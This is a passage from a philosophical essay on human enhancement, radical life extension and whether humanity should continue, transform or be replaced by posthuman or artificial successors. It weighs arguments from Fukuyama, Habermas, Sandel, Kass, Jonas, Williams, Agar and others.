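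Fukuyama might say instead that Factor X belongs to every member of a species whose typical members have these traits. That would include infants and people with severe disabilities, but it would also make human worth much harder to lose. If a man who cannot speak or reason keeps his standing because he is human, a woman with a far better memory than anyone now alive presumably keeps hers. Fukuyama needs a Factor X that all humans have today, despite their enormous differences, but that enhancement would remove, and he does not identify one. Biologists' doubts about whether the species has a fixed nature make it harder to find one.

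A more general objection is that facts about our nature cannot tell us what rights anyone should have. *Notes Our Posthuman Future*, a reader's summary of the book, reports that Fukuyama follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in answering that human wants, needs and desires connect how things are with how they ought to be. This is reasonable, since it would be odd if human needs had no bearing on what we owe humans. But posthuman needs would presumably bear on what we owe posthumans in the same way, so the answer does not support drawing a moral line around the human species.

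Fukuyama also fears what would happen in practice if people stopped believing in a shared essence. Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as if there were a fixed amount of it, so that including posthumans would mean excluding infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from others. Bostrom sees no reason why they could not also extend it to posthumans, whether "flesh or silicon". This history is encouraging, but the people who gained moral status were no more capable than those who had excluded them, so it is weaker evidence of how newcomers would treat us if they were cleverer and stronger.

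George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first in self-defence. They want the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. Bostrom replies that enhancement would more likely produce a continuum of people than two hostile species, and that laws already stop groups from enslaving those they could overpower. For example, the tallest nine-tenths of the population do not gang up on the shortest tenth, although they could. Height is a weak comparison, though, because being tall does not help anybody escape the law. Bostrom makes an exception for beings powerful enough to take over the planet, including superintelligent machines, and says that whoever wants to create one must first ensure that it has humane inclinations.

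One can worry about equality without believing in a human essence. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that a programme to make people morally better by biological means would need to cover the whole of society to work as promised. Such a programme might damage egalitarian social and political relations even if it never worked. This narrower argument is easier to defend than Fukuyama's because it rests on how people would treat each other rather than on human nature.

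### Whether posthumans could outrank us

Even if posthumans treated everyone exactly as morality requires, ordinary humans might still have something to fear, because morality might require less of posthumans than we would like. Most people think it is permissible to use monkeys in some medical experiments where using people would be wrong, and they usually explain this by the capacities that monkeys lack. If some beings surpassed us as far as we surpass monkeys, it might be permissible for them to use us. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls such beings "post-persons". He thinks they are possible and that creating them would be wrong.

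Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status in this way. He treats the moral status of persons as a threshold. On the Kantian view he tentatively prefers, a being crosses the threshold if it can give and respond to reasons, and so can be accountable to others. Having more of this capacity does not raise its status further. We already accept that a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a man who finds it hard to follow an argument. Posthumans might be wiser and more admirable than we are, and so have more dignity in the sense of excellence, but their moral status would be the same as ours.

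*Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* notes that Kant applies his principle to all rational beings, not only humans. On a Kantian account, any synthetic humans created with rational capacities and personhood would have the same moral status as everyone else.

It is less clear that there can be only one threshold for persons. The capacity to answer for one's conduct comes in degrees, and even a well-trained dog has a little of it, though we still place the dog below the threshold. Beings who almost never suffered from prejudice or weakness of will might think that we, too, have only a little, and draw another threshold above us. Buchanan finds it hard to imagine what a higher threshold would involve, but a monkey would presumably have the same difficulty with ours. A higher status would be bad for us, but that does not count against it either, since we would expect humans to find the view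 that nobody outranks them attractive.

Many enhancements would not raise the question of moral status. *Weak transhumanism* mentions someone who can run at 100 miles an hour, which would be astonishing but no reason to give the runner a different status. Gray (2020) understands moral status as vulnerability, so radical enhancement might lower it, the reverse of the usual worry. There is so little agreement about what moral status depends on that neither Agar nor Buchanan can be very confident about how enhancement would affect it.

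Thomas Douglas is more sympathetic than Buchanan to the possibility of post-persons, and he also criticises the way Buchanan argues for enhancement. Buchanan's target is the view that the reasons against enhancement are so obviously decisive that nobody needs to weigh them against the benefits. He attributes this view to Fukuyama, Kass and the political philosopher Michael Sandel, and answers their reasons. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) agrees that the view is false but thinks Buchanan and his opponents both miss the best case for it, which concerns harm to other people.

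One of these harms, losing any say in how the world is run, could befall us even if Buchanan is right about thresholds and we keep our equal moral status. We think we are entitled to run political institutions that are too complicated for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. Douglas observes that vastly enhanced beings might likewise be entitled to run institutions too complicated for us. They could exclude us without thinking that we counted for less, just as most people believe that children have full moral status but still don't let them vote.

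Douglas's own answer to Agar, in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), does not depend on whether a higher status exists. Agar expects post-persons to make ordinary persons worse off, much as humans have made rhesus monkeys worse off. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which humans treated animals only as they should. If morality required humans to compensate the animals they harmed, those animals might be no worse off than in a world without humans, and we might likewise be no worse off in a world with post-persons.

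Douglas thinks creating post-persons could be justified even if ordinary persons ended up worse off. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world of animals and deciding whether to add persons. The persons would make life worse for the other animals, but many of the persons would live rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that adding them would be wrong. Post-persons might live even better lives. Existing people who became post-persons and kept their identities would also gain, because others could less easily sacrifice them.

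Adequate compensation would remove most of Agar's objection. Outweighing the harm would not reassure anyone who feared becoming one of the animals in the story. That approach relies on the same impersonal weighing that leads Shiller to recommend replacement, and the observer, unlike us, has no place in the world he is choosing.

### Designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), is concerned with the people whom others design. His argument has three premises:

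1. To live as a free and equal person, someone must be able to see herself as the author of her own life and as the equal of those around her.
2. She can see herself in this way only if no other person determined the natural endowment with which her life began.
3. If her parents selected her genes to suit their own preferences, they did determine part of that endowment, and she can neither undo what they did nor do the same to them.

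Habermas concludes that genetic design may damage both the child's freedom and her equality. He thinks it differs from upbringing because a teenager can challenge her upbringing and reject much of it, but cannot do the same with her genome. He connects the second premise with Arendt's idea of birth as a new beginning. He would still allow parents to prevent serious disease, since they can presume that the child would agree.

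In a sentence that Bostrom quotes, Habermas says only that we "cannot rule out" that knowing her genes were programmed would restrict a person's choices and upset her equal relations with others. Bostrom answers that someone whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as someone who got them by chance. She may have more, because health, talent and self-control give a person more lives to choose from. In the 1970s, people similarly predicted that children conceived by *in vitro* fertilisation would suffer severely on learning that they came from a test tube, and the predictions turned out to be false. Bostrom adds that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might later feel her parents had programmed her to play the violin.

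These replies work well against a prediction about how designed children would feel, but less well against the claim that design creates an unequal relationship regardless of anyone's feelings. *In vitro* fertilisation does not test that claim, because it need not involve choosing a child's traits. The Mozart case is closer, and it suggests that parents may influence a child's talents before birth without becoming her masters. Much probably depends on what they choose. Parents who select for a good memory leave their daughter free to use it as she likes, while parents who want a concert violinist and select for little else make more of her decisions for her.

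Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, had a similar fear for whole generations. He wrote that the living would have power over defenceless descendants, who would be in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replies that our descendants would have better technology and could use it to reverse any of our choices they disliked. This may be true of later generations as a whole, but a woman of forty who resents the temperament her parents chose has already lived with it for forty years.

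Habermas's argument also gives no objection to the adults in Bostrom's account, who freely choose each step towards becoming posthuman. A person who chooses to enhance himself is hardly less the author of his life for doing so.

### Life as a gift

Sandel objects to enhancement even when it is safe, fair and voluntary. He argues that we should appreciate our talents and our children as gifts, which we did not wholly make and cannot wholly control. He believes enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature ("hyperagency") that may destroy this appreciation, and concludes that we have reason to resist enhancement whatever its benefits. He thinks parents should be open to "the unbidden" and accept the child they get instead of choosing its traits. He also thinks that talented people who see their gifts as luck have more reason to share the rewards with the less lucky.

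Roache and Savulescu test this by imagining a technology that gives people more "factor X", a name they borrow for whatever bioconservatives value and think enhancement endangers, including wisdom, humility and the appreciation of gifts. Parents who used it would be more open to the unbidden than parents are now, and everyone who used it would be the sort of person bioconservatives want us to be. If Sandel would still object, he must be objecting to something besides the loss of these attitudes.

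Roache and Savulescu suggest that a bioconservative might call such an enhancement dehumanising, or say that it could give people too much factor X. Sandel could also reply that using a technique of mastery to become humble is somewhat self-defeating. But people go on retreats and take up meditation for much the same purpose, and few of us think that planning to become humble prevents them from being so.

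Another difficulty is that the second premise concerns motives, and people enhance themselves for many reasons. A daughter who wants to need less sleep so that she can nurse her father at night has no ambition to remake human nature. Douglas also notes that neither this objection to enhancement nor the complaint that it is unnatural clearly identifies harm to anyone else. On a plausible liberal principle, society should permit voluntary practices unless they harm others, though Sandel may reject that principle.

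Sandel is persuasive in the narrower claim that a life with nothing unasked for would lack something. Parents who could accept only a child with the traits they had chosen would be worse parents for it. But posthumans could also see much of life as a gift, including children whose traits they had left to chance. The way of living Sandel defends belongs to dignity as excellence, and someone who did not live that way would have the same rights as everyone else.

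### Repugnance as a guide

Kass has a different defence for people who feel that enhancement is wrong but cannot say why. Writing about human cloning in 1997, he proposed that deep and widespread repugnance can express a wisdom we cannot fully put into words. Most people are more certain that incest and cannibalism are wrong than of any argument that they are. Kass thinks the same could be true of some new technologies. Roache and Savulescu quote his later remark that, with enhancement, "initial repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments".

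The standard objection is that many people once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage, and their disgust was not wise. Roache and Savulescu add that intuitions vary from person to person and change over time. Raymond Vande Wiele so strongly opposed *in vitro* fertilisation that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but a decade later, in 1983, he became co-director of a clinic that offered it. Kass himself complains that the public has been "softened up" to the idea of cloning. If people can get used to things that are wrong, their later comfort with a practice does not show that it is right. Their early discomfort is also weak evidence that it is wrong, so we need some other way to tell which reaction to trust.

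Kass can appeal to tradition, as Edmund Burke did when he defended the inherited British constitution against radical reform. A feeling that many generations have shared may reflect more experience than one person's argument. Roache and Savulescu answer that the tradition includes long-standing efforts to improve the human condition, as well as much disagreement. The wish to be cleverer or stronger comes from a culture that has long admired intelligence and strength.

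A fairly modest claim survives. All moral reasoning relies on intuitions at some point, as Roache and Savulescu accept, and strong repugnance is a good reason to slow down and look for what might be wrong. Someone horrified by *Replace* may have noticed a loss she cannot yet name. But if years of looking turn up nothing, the horror should count for less than it did at first.

### The beings who can bear responsibility

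Jonas has an argument of another kind, which he gives in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Earlier moral philosophers could take it for granted that humanity would continue, because nobody had the power to end it or remake it. Modern technology has given us that power, so Jonas thinks we need a new imperative, to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. His reasoning is roughly this:

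1. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for others and for the future.
2. Our first responsibility is to ensure that there continue to be beings who can take responsibility.
3. We must therefore preserve humanity, and preserve it in a form in which people can still be responsible.

Jonas thinks we owe this duty to what he calls the idea of Man, not to future individuals, who do not exist and so cannot claim a right to be born. His argument therefore applies even to a painless, voluntary extinction, which makes it unusually useful to a defender of *Continue*. He thinks that a person may sometimes gamble with his own life, but that humanity has no right to commit suicide, even if everybody agrees to it.

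The first premise may not stay true. If artificial successors could understand what they were doing, care for vulnerable beings and answer for their mistakes, responsibility would still exist after the last human died. Jonas could reply that responsibility, as he understands it, begins with a parent's response to a helpless newborn, and that beings who were never helpless might not understand it. But he would have to show that this applied to the successors in question, since a being made of silicon could be fragile and could depend on others while it learned.

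Jonas's better answer is that when the outcome is uncertain and the stakes are this high, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. We know that humans can bear responsibility, but it might be very hard to establish whether any machine could do so or could only produce the words of someone who did, and a mistake would be permanent.

Rules of this sort can forbid too much. Douglas discusses a strong precautionary principle under which we should reject any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. Neil Manson and Cass Sunstein object that rejecting a policy can be riskier than adopting it. If we apply the principle to every option, including leaving things as they are, it may forbid them all. Without enhancement, for example, humans might fail to deal with climate change or some other global threat. The objection weakens any argument from caution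 that Jonas might make against enhancement in general. It gives much less support to *Replace*, because if we handed the world over to successors whose capacity for responsibility is in doubt, and they turned out to lack it, we would bring about the outcome he wants to avoid.

### What the arguments imply for the three futures

Sandel's argument applies most directly to *Transform*, where people deliberately remake themselves. Habermas's doesn't apply to adults who choose their own changes, but it would apply if the change took several generations and parents designed their children along the way. Fukuyama's worry is most serious while some people have changed and others have not. If everyone changed together, their equal rights could rest on whatever they shared. Jonas would object only if the change destroyed people's capacity for responsibility, and people who became wiser and lived longer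 might take the future more seriously than we do.

Most of these arguments are surprisingly weak against *Replace*. Respect for human dignity, like the objection to treating people as containers, protects people who exist, and nobody violates the rights of the last humans in *Replace*. If successors and humans lived side by side for a time, Fukuyama's and Agar's fears would be relevant only during that time. Sandel could object to the ambition behind the project, and Kass could appeal to the horror that many people feel at it. Only Jonas directly claims that humans must continue to exist, and his claim holds only while nobody else can take over the responsibility.

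Habermas's argument is relevant to how people would make the successors, since a conscious machine's character might be designed far more thoroughly than any child's. But this is an objection to wronging the machine, and it presupposes that the machine is someone who ought to be free and equal. Buchanan's threshold would cover such a machine if it could respond to reasons, as it would an enhanced human being, and Jonas would have reason to protect it if it could bear responsibility. Only an argument that reserves moral standing for the human species would exclude posthuman persons, and defenders of Factor X have found that version of it hardest to explain.

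## Whether human goods depend on human limits

Kass and Sandel fear that people who overcame their limits would become shallow. Several writers have turned this fear into an argument that love, courage, compassion and achievement are valuable only for beings who can lose, fail and die. If they are right, a defender of *Continue* need not accept that *Transform* would be worth 150, because removing the limits would also remove much of the value that 150 is supposed to represent.

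The argument has two premises:

1. Some of the best things in human life depend on human limits.
2. Whatever took their place would be worth less.

A good can depend on a limit in two ways. The limit may be part of what the good is, as danger is part of courage, so that nobody could have the good without the limit. Or the limit may only prompt people to pursue the good, as a deadline prompts a writer to finish her book, in which case something else could prompt them instead.

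### Odysseus and Calypso

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays on her island as her husband. He admits that his wife Penelope is mortal and less beautiful, but he still wants to go home, even if a god wrecks his ship on the way. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from this choice in her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990). She thinks most readers want Odysseus to leave, because the qualities they admire in him would have no use on the island. Homer's gods cannot die, so they cannot risk their lives for anyone. Their love affairs are playful because they have little to lose, and they hardly need justice or politics, which exist for creatures who go hungry and get hurt.

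Nussbaum had already defended the general claim in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986). First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as writing, "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage." She also thinks people's willingness to love despite love's instability has a beauty that a completely trustworthy love would lack.

She is right about physical courage, which by definition involves facing danger. It is less clear that she is right about love. A man whose wife could never die or leave him would not need courage to love her, but he might love her just as much.

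The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Calypso offers immortality only together with exile. *Political Theory on Death and Dying* suggests that Odysseus is driven by his strong love of his own, and longs to return home even if he must eventually die. On this reading, he accepts death in order to go home, but does not want it for itself. To test whether he valued mortality itself, we would have to imagine Calypso offering to make Penelope, their son and the rest of Ithaca immortal too, and few readers would think less of him for accepting that offer.

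Nussbaum thinks people may try to overcome some of their limits. *Of transcendence* (Lele, 2012) contrasts an ascent beyond the physical world with the "transcendence by descent" that Nussbaum endorses, in which people go beyond their own limits. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes transcendence, on her account, as internal and always rooted in the human context. A runner may try to run faster than anyone has before, but doing so is an achievement only because she does it with a human body. Nussbaum also thinks people may rightly fear death and fight against it. She objects to the wish to leave human life altogether, but it is hard to say when someone has left it. A vaccinated child has not, and Odysseus perhaps would have if he had accepted immortality from Calypso. A woman still healthy at 170, whom Bostrom would call posthuman, could be counted either way.

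Nussbaum has also examined an ancient argument that life is like a banquet, which comes to a natural and appropriate end. In *Comments on Nussbaum*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer takes the argument to be that activities in an immortal life could not have a value recognisably like the value we now attach to them. This would establish at most the first premise, because immortals might have goods that we could not recognise and that were worth more than ours.

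### Boredom or a change of character

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that living for ever would be bad even for someone who stayed young. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, took an elixir of life at 42 and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, even to whether she sings or is silent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

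Williams does not think death is harmless. He holds that people have "categorical desires", which give them a reason to be alive at all, unlike the wish for a comfortable chair, which matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. A woman who wants to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up has such desires, and death is bad for her because it frustrates them. But Williams thinks she would eventually run out of them. Roughly, his argument is this:

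1. Over an endless life, a person's character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
2. If it stays the same, everything that could matter to someone of that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will be bored.
3. If it changes enough to keep her interested, her later life will have too little to do with her present reasons for wanting to go on.
4. So she has no good reason to want to live for ever.

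Fischer's best-known reply is to the second premise. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A man who climbs a mountain just to prove that he can may never want to climb it again. But people who tire of good food, sex, music or, for some people, prayer want them again after a while, so an immortal who spaced them out sensibly need not be bored for long. Fischer also accuses Williams of a double standard, since nobody thinks a life of eighty years must be free of boredom to be worth living.

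Williams could answer that an appetite for dinner, however often it returns, is not a reason to stay alive. That answer is fair about dinner but less so about music, because some people do live for music.

The third premise is also open to doubt. A woman of twenty usually wants to reach eighty, although she cannot know what she will care about by then and might find much of it dull now. Williams can reply that a person changes only to a limited degree in eighty years but might change without limit in eternity. The woman may therefore have good reason to want several more centuries but not to want to live forever.

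Later work has not settled the matter. Gorman interprets Williams in a way that avoids the charge of a double standard, but concludes that even Williams's best argument supports only the weaker thesis that, although some people with an unusual psychology might be happy living for ever, nobody has good grounds to bet that she is one of them. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams against his usual critics, whereas Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, concludes that immortal life can be desirable. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) finds that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems the fairest verdict, since the question is about lives of ten thousand years and the main example is a fictional character.

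Gorman's bet also looks better if people can withdraw from it. Makropulos has to keep taking the elixir to stay alive, so she can stop when she has had enough, and she does. A transhumanist who wants five hundred healthy years, with the option of stopping sooner, can accept Williams's whole argument. Williams also thought most people die too early.

### Kass on the benefits of mortality

Kass defends a lifespan much closer to the present one. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things and adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000, he tries to show that mortality is a blessing for every individual, "whether he knows it or not". He means that it is good for us that a full life has a built-in end. He does not mean that anyone's early death is good, or even that the event of death itself is ever good. He leaves any life after death out of the argument, and he expects to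 persuade few people.

He offers four benefits:

- **Interest.** He doubts that more of the same would bring more pleasure. If careers lasted longer, would professional tennis players really enjoy playing 25% more games? Would a Don Juan feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000?
- **Seriousness.** People who know that their time is short try to do something worthwhile with it. Homer's gods have all the time they want, and live as frivolous spectators of the mortals.
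- **Beauty and love.** We may treasure beautiful things and one another more because neither will last, and Kass wonders how deeply one deathless being could love another.
- **Virtue.** Only someone who can die can give her life for something, whether at once on a battlefield or slowly, by spending her limited years on it.

If twenty more years would add as little as the argument about interest implies, losing twenty should matter little too. Yet most of the elderly hospital patients whom Bostrom cites would give up little or none of the time they had left. The argument about seriousness depends on death motivating people, and Kass concedes that some people do not need that motivation. He says that the desire to understand can do without it and that the best friendships seem capable of growing indefinitely, though he calls these rare exceptions. But learning and friendship are a large part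 of what Bostrom hopes longer lives would be for, so a transhumanist could accept the exceptions and plan to spend the extra time on them.

The argument about virtue is stronger, because sacrifice requires the possibility of loss. But a cure for ageing would not remove that possibility. A soldier who never aged could still be shot, and if he died shielding a comrade, he would give up centuries of life instead of decades.

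Kass also argues that an immortal would not be like us at all, so anyone who chooses immortality is confused, because she wants a great good that she could have only by becoming someone else. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* objects that he assumes, without explaining why, that technologies that would let someone be human for longer threaten her humanity. This objection is fair if the technologies add thirty years to a life. Kass would reply that nobody who accepts ten more healthy years can find a principled reason to refuse the next ten, so even a modest wish for more life is a wish never to die.

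Another difficulty concerns what people would do if they agreed with Kass. *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, published in First Things, suggests that having to choose mortality as a condition of love, greatness and meaningful work may be beyond us. We put up with death partly because we cannot avoid it. An eighty-year-old woman would need unusual conviction to refuse a safe life-extending treatment so that her remaining years would be more serious. Kass could take this as a reason never to develop the treatment, but it could also be a sign that few people believe in the benefits of mortality.

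His most interesting argument is about children. He thinks most of us stop looking at the world with fresh eyes, however healthy we are. Little surprises us, we no longer get angry at injustice, and many of us "go to sleep long before our deaths". The young bring hope and boldness, but they need room, so the old must "wither and give ground". This argument resembles Arendt's idea that every birth is a new beginning, and it would count heavily against a future in which the same people stayed in charge for a thousand years and had few children.

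The appeal to the benefits of mortality is a much less reliable argument against *Replace*. If a generation should make way for fresher minds, Shiller can ask why humanity should not do the same. Kass would answer that we make way for our own grandchildren, to whom we hand down our hopes and traditions. But that answer would rely on our tie to our descendants rather than on the benefits of being mortal.

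### Losing touch with what we value

Agar's argument against becoming posthuman does not need the second premise. Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the conservative bias* that Agar thinks we have reason to refuse radical enhancement even if it would give us objectively better things, because we would stop caring about what we value now. Agar uses an example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with "pod people", who have no emotions and are quite content. He does not think being a pod person is objectively bad, but he thinks a human would be making a mistake by becoming one, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards.

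Agar explains the mistake by saying that some values are relative to a species. Davies thinks the reason to avoid a change depends on how much a person values what they would lose, not on their species, so it will be strong for some people and weak for others. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and have good reason to prevent it, even though she would still be human. A man who has always found his emotions a torment might lose little by joining the emotionless pod people.

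Agar is especially worried about radical cognitive enhancement. He borrows MacIntyre's distinction between an activity's external goods, such as prize money in chess, and its internal goods, which people get only by taking part. A vastly enhanced chess player might win more prizes but lose some of the internal goods that human players now find in the game. Marriages could suffer too. If a woman enhanced her mind and her husband did not, their shared interests might come to seem as simple to her as a child's. If both enhanced their minds, Agar expects their interests to diverge.

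Davies doubts some of this. Two music lovers might outgrow Bach and still love music, so he sees no reason why they should drift apart. Very intelligent people enjoy food, sex, travel and sport with less intelligent people. But he accepts that the risk is real and that it gives many people a pro tanto reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement. He also raises a problem for Agar. This reason applies only to radical enhancement, which also has the greatest benefits, and those benefits may outweigh it.

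Davies is not convinced that changing slowly, as Bostrom recommends, is enough to avoid the loss. He imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and after many years stay together only for the voters' sake. They have changed gradually and now find their early love naïve. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. So Bostrom also needs his other conditions, particularly that people keep many of their relationships and basic desires.

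Agar also fears that enhancement would have no natural end. Children give up one set of interests after another, but this is worth it because they reach adulthood, when they can make lasting plans. Someone who could always become cleverer might never reach that point. Davies compares her to someone walking along an endless beach that keeps getting slightly better. The walker could go on for ever and never swim, but most of us would eventually put down our towels, knowing the spot was somewhat arbitrary. The same answer works against Kass's claim that wanting ten more years means wanting endless life.

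Agar predicts that people who no longer aged would become recluses, because a fatal accident would deprive them of so much more life. Even a drive to the cinema might not be worth the risk. Davies replies that people do not calculate like this, and that the longer someone stays at home, the more she will want company. He also thinks that ending ageing differs in kind from radically enhancing the mind. He gives the example of Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If we tell her that it is illegal, she may still wish that she could, whereas convincing her that it is cruel removes the desire. A man who stopped ageing and became afraid of the roads would be like Petra when only the law deters her. He would still love his wife, and his love would give him a motive to overcome the fear, whereas a man with a radically enhanced mind might no longer see what he had loved in his wife.

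Davies therefore concludes that Agar's argument gives some reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement but none to avoid ending ageing. This is persuasive against Agar, whose worry about long lives concerns risk. Williams and Kass raise a different worry, that three centuries of marriage might wear out a man's feelings for his wife even if his mind were never enhanced. If so, a longer life could change what he values as directly as cognitive enhancement could.

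### The religious form

Two Catholic documents of 2026 defend human limits in religious terms. One is *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican. The Vatican authorised its publication in February with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. The Commission holds that human beings are both great and fragile. It warns equally against trusting technology to abolish our fragility and against resigning ourselves to every limitation.

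In the Commission's view, only human beings know that they are finite, and they can respond to this in four ways. They can treat finitude as all there is, flee from it into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with it, or live in the tension between the finite and the infinite while hoping for fulfilment as a gift. The Commission sees transhumanism as a naive and arrogant presumption. It also rejects "posthumanism", by which it means the view that no distinctive human form deserves to be preserved, and calls this a kind of escapism. It denies that "any form of substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tension, so it rejects *Replace* outright.

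Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In paragraphs 112 to 120, Leo distinguishes relieving suffering from devaluing human limits. Someone can support a doctor who treats an old man's pain and still reject a relative's view that the man's life is worth less because he needs help to dress.

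An atheist can accept that distinction. To see how much else in the religious case needs faith, it helps to set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Human beings know that they are finite, and they long for something no finite thing can give.
2. Longer lives and greater powers would not satisfy this longing.
3. Human life is a gift from God, who will fulfil the longing.
4. So we should not try to fulfil it by remaking or replacing humanity.

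The first two steps need no faith, and Kass argues for both by what he calls natural reason. In Plato's *Symposium*, Aristophanes says we long for our missing other half, and Socrates says we long for wisdom. Kass points out that a longer life would not by itself supply either. One can doubt that everybody has such longings, but that is a question about psychology. The third step does need faith, and the fourth depends on the third. Without God, nothing might ever satisfy the longing, and a being without it might be better off than we are.

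The Catholic case also differs from Kass's more than it first appears to. The Commission writes that grace overcomes "limitation, finitude and transience" and lets us share in the life of the risen Christ. A Christian who expects the blessed to love one another forever cannot also hold that love needs death. The Commission objects that transhumanists try to achieve by technology what human beings can only receive. That objection does not imply that the goods of human life would disappear if nobody died.

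### What longer lives have done so far

People have already weakened some human limits, so there is a little evidence about what happens to human goods when they do. Average life expectancy worldwide was about 32 years in 1900, according to historical estimates, and is now about 73, according to the United Nations. Much of the rise came from saving infants and children, whose deaths Kass never defended. But remaining life expectancy also rose for older people, from about twelve years for a 65-year-old American in 1900 to nearly twenty now.

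Longer lives do not seem to have made people love less or stop trying to achieve things. In 1900 parents commonly lost a child, which is now rare in rich countries. Hardly anyone thinks parents today love their children less as a result. This is good evidence against the claim that every reduction in vulnerability makes us love less.

Agar thinks that people became less willing to take risks as their lives lengthened, and he sees this as a drawback of longer life. As evidence, he compares people today with fourteenth-century peasants, and soldiers in the Iraq war with those in the First World War. Davies answers that peasants had no choice about fighting for their lord or giving birth in dangerous conditions, so the risks they faced are weak evidence of how willing they were to take them. Davies adds that armies have become more professional and that the public knows more about what soldiers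 go through.

The evidence shows that human goods can survive much longer average lives, but not that they would survive if nobody ever aged. Everyone still dies, almost always before 110, and most people still expect to become frail.

### Taking away one limit at a time

Losing different human limits would affect different goods, so it is more useful to imagine removing one limit at a time, while keeping the others, and consider what would happen to a particular good. Writers on both sides tend to discuss the limits all together.

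If nobody ever died, marriage would change, perhaps a good deal, but most of what people value in it could survive. Spouses could not be widowed or die for each other, and they would have to promise to stay together for ever or for some other term, rather than until death. They could still quarrel, grow bored or fall in love with someone else, and they would still have to decide each day how to treat each other.

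If nothing could injure a human body or make it ill, physical courage would vanish. A man who walked into a burning house to fetch a neighbour's child would still be helpful, but he would no longer be brave. Moral courage would survive, because a woman who contradicts her friends in public risks losing them however tough her body is. Compassion for the sick would vanish because no one would be sick. That loss is hard to regret, since nobody would break a friend's leg in order to have someone to comfort. The second premise is weakest for goods like these, which are valuable mainly as responses to something bad, because a world that no longer needed them might be better without them.

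If new people began life as capable adults, without a dependent childhood, they might have teachers and friends, but nobody would look after them as parents look after a baby. They would never trust someone before they could judge whether she deserved it. That kind of love would vanish. Like compassion for the sick, it responds to a need, but unlike that compassion, it is something most parents value for its own sake, and they would not want a child who skipped the first eighteen years. Defenders of limits rarely discuss childhood dependence as fully as they discuss death, though it may be their best case.

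Finally, human intelligence is limited. If everyone became a thousand times cleverer, a theorem that took a mathematician ten years to prove might be obvious, and chess might be as dull as noughts and crosses is to adults. Those achievements would lose much of their point. But there would be harder theorems, and the mathematician could still spend ten years failing to prove one. Achievement would vanish only for a mind that found nothing difficult, and no finite enhancement would produce such a mind.

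Some human goods need limits of some kind. Love and courage require something to lose, and achievement requires the possibility of failure. But these goods do not require a lifespan of eighty years or a brain of the present size. Enhanced people would still face accidents, scarcity, rejection and problems too hard for them. So the argument from limits is strong against the wish to be a Homeric god but fairly weak against *Transform*, unless people also give up childhood.

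Conscious artificial successors could have limits too. They might be fragile, run short of energy, and lose friends they could not restore from a copy. They could begin as helpless learners whom others had to raise. Shiller proposes leaving out ageing and cruelty, but he could keep other human limits. If the successors in *Replace* could lose, fail and die, their love and courage would have whatever value limits give these goods. The defender of *Continue* would then need another reason to prefer that the lovers be human.

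## Conserving existing value

One reason to prefer that the lovers be human is that human lovers already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. If he is right, we have a reason to choose *Continue* even if the successors in *Replace* would live better than we do and their love would be worth as much as ours.

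Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's late papers, explains in the *Editor's Preface* that Cohen wrote the essay in response to a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside money. In one version Cohen replaced All Souls with an invented college, because critics might mock the argument as the parochial concern of a member of an elite institution, but Otsuka restored the real one. People who argue for preserving humanity could be mocked in a similar way, since they are part of it, but belonging to something doesn't make a person wrong about its value.

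### Two ways of valuing a college

Suppose that All Souls could promote research better if it reorganised itself so thoroughly that little of the present college remained. Someone who cares only about the amount of good research in the world should welcome the change. Cohen thinks this person overlooks that the college itself is worth keeping as the particular valuable thing it is. This attitude is particular valuing, and an outsider could share it. A fellow who has spent thirty years at All Souls may also value it because it is *his* college. This is personal valuing, which depends on a special relation between the valuer and the thing.

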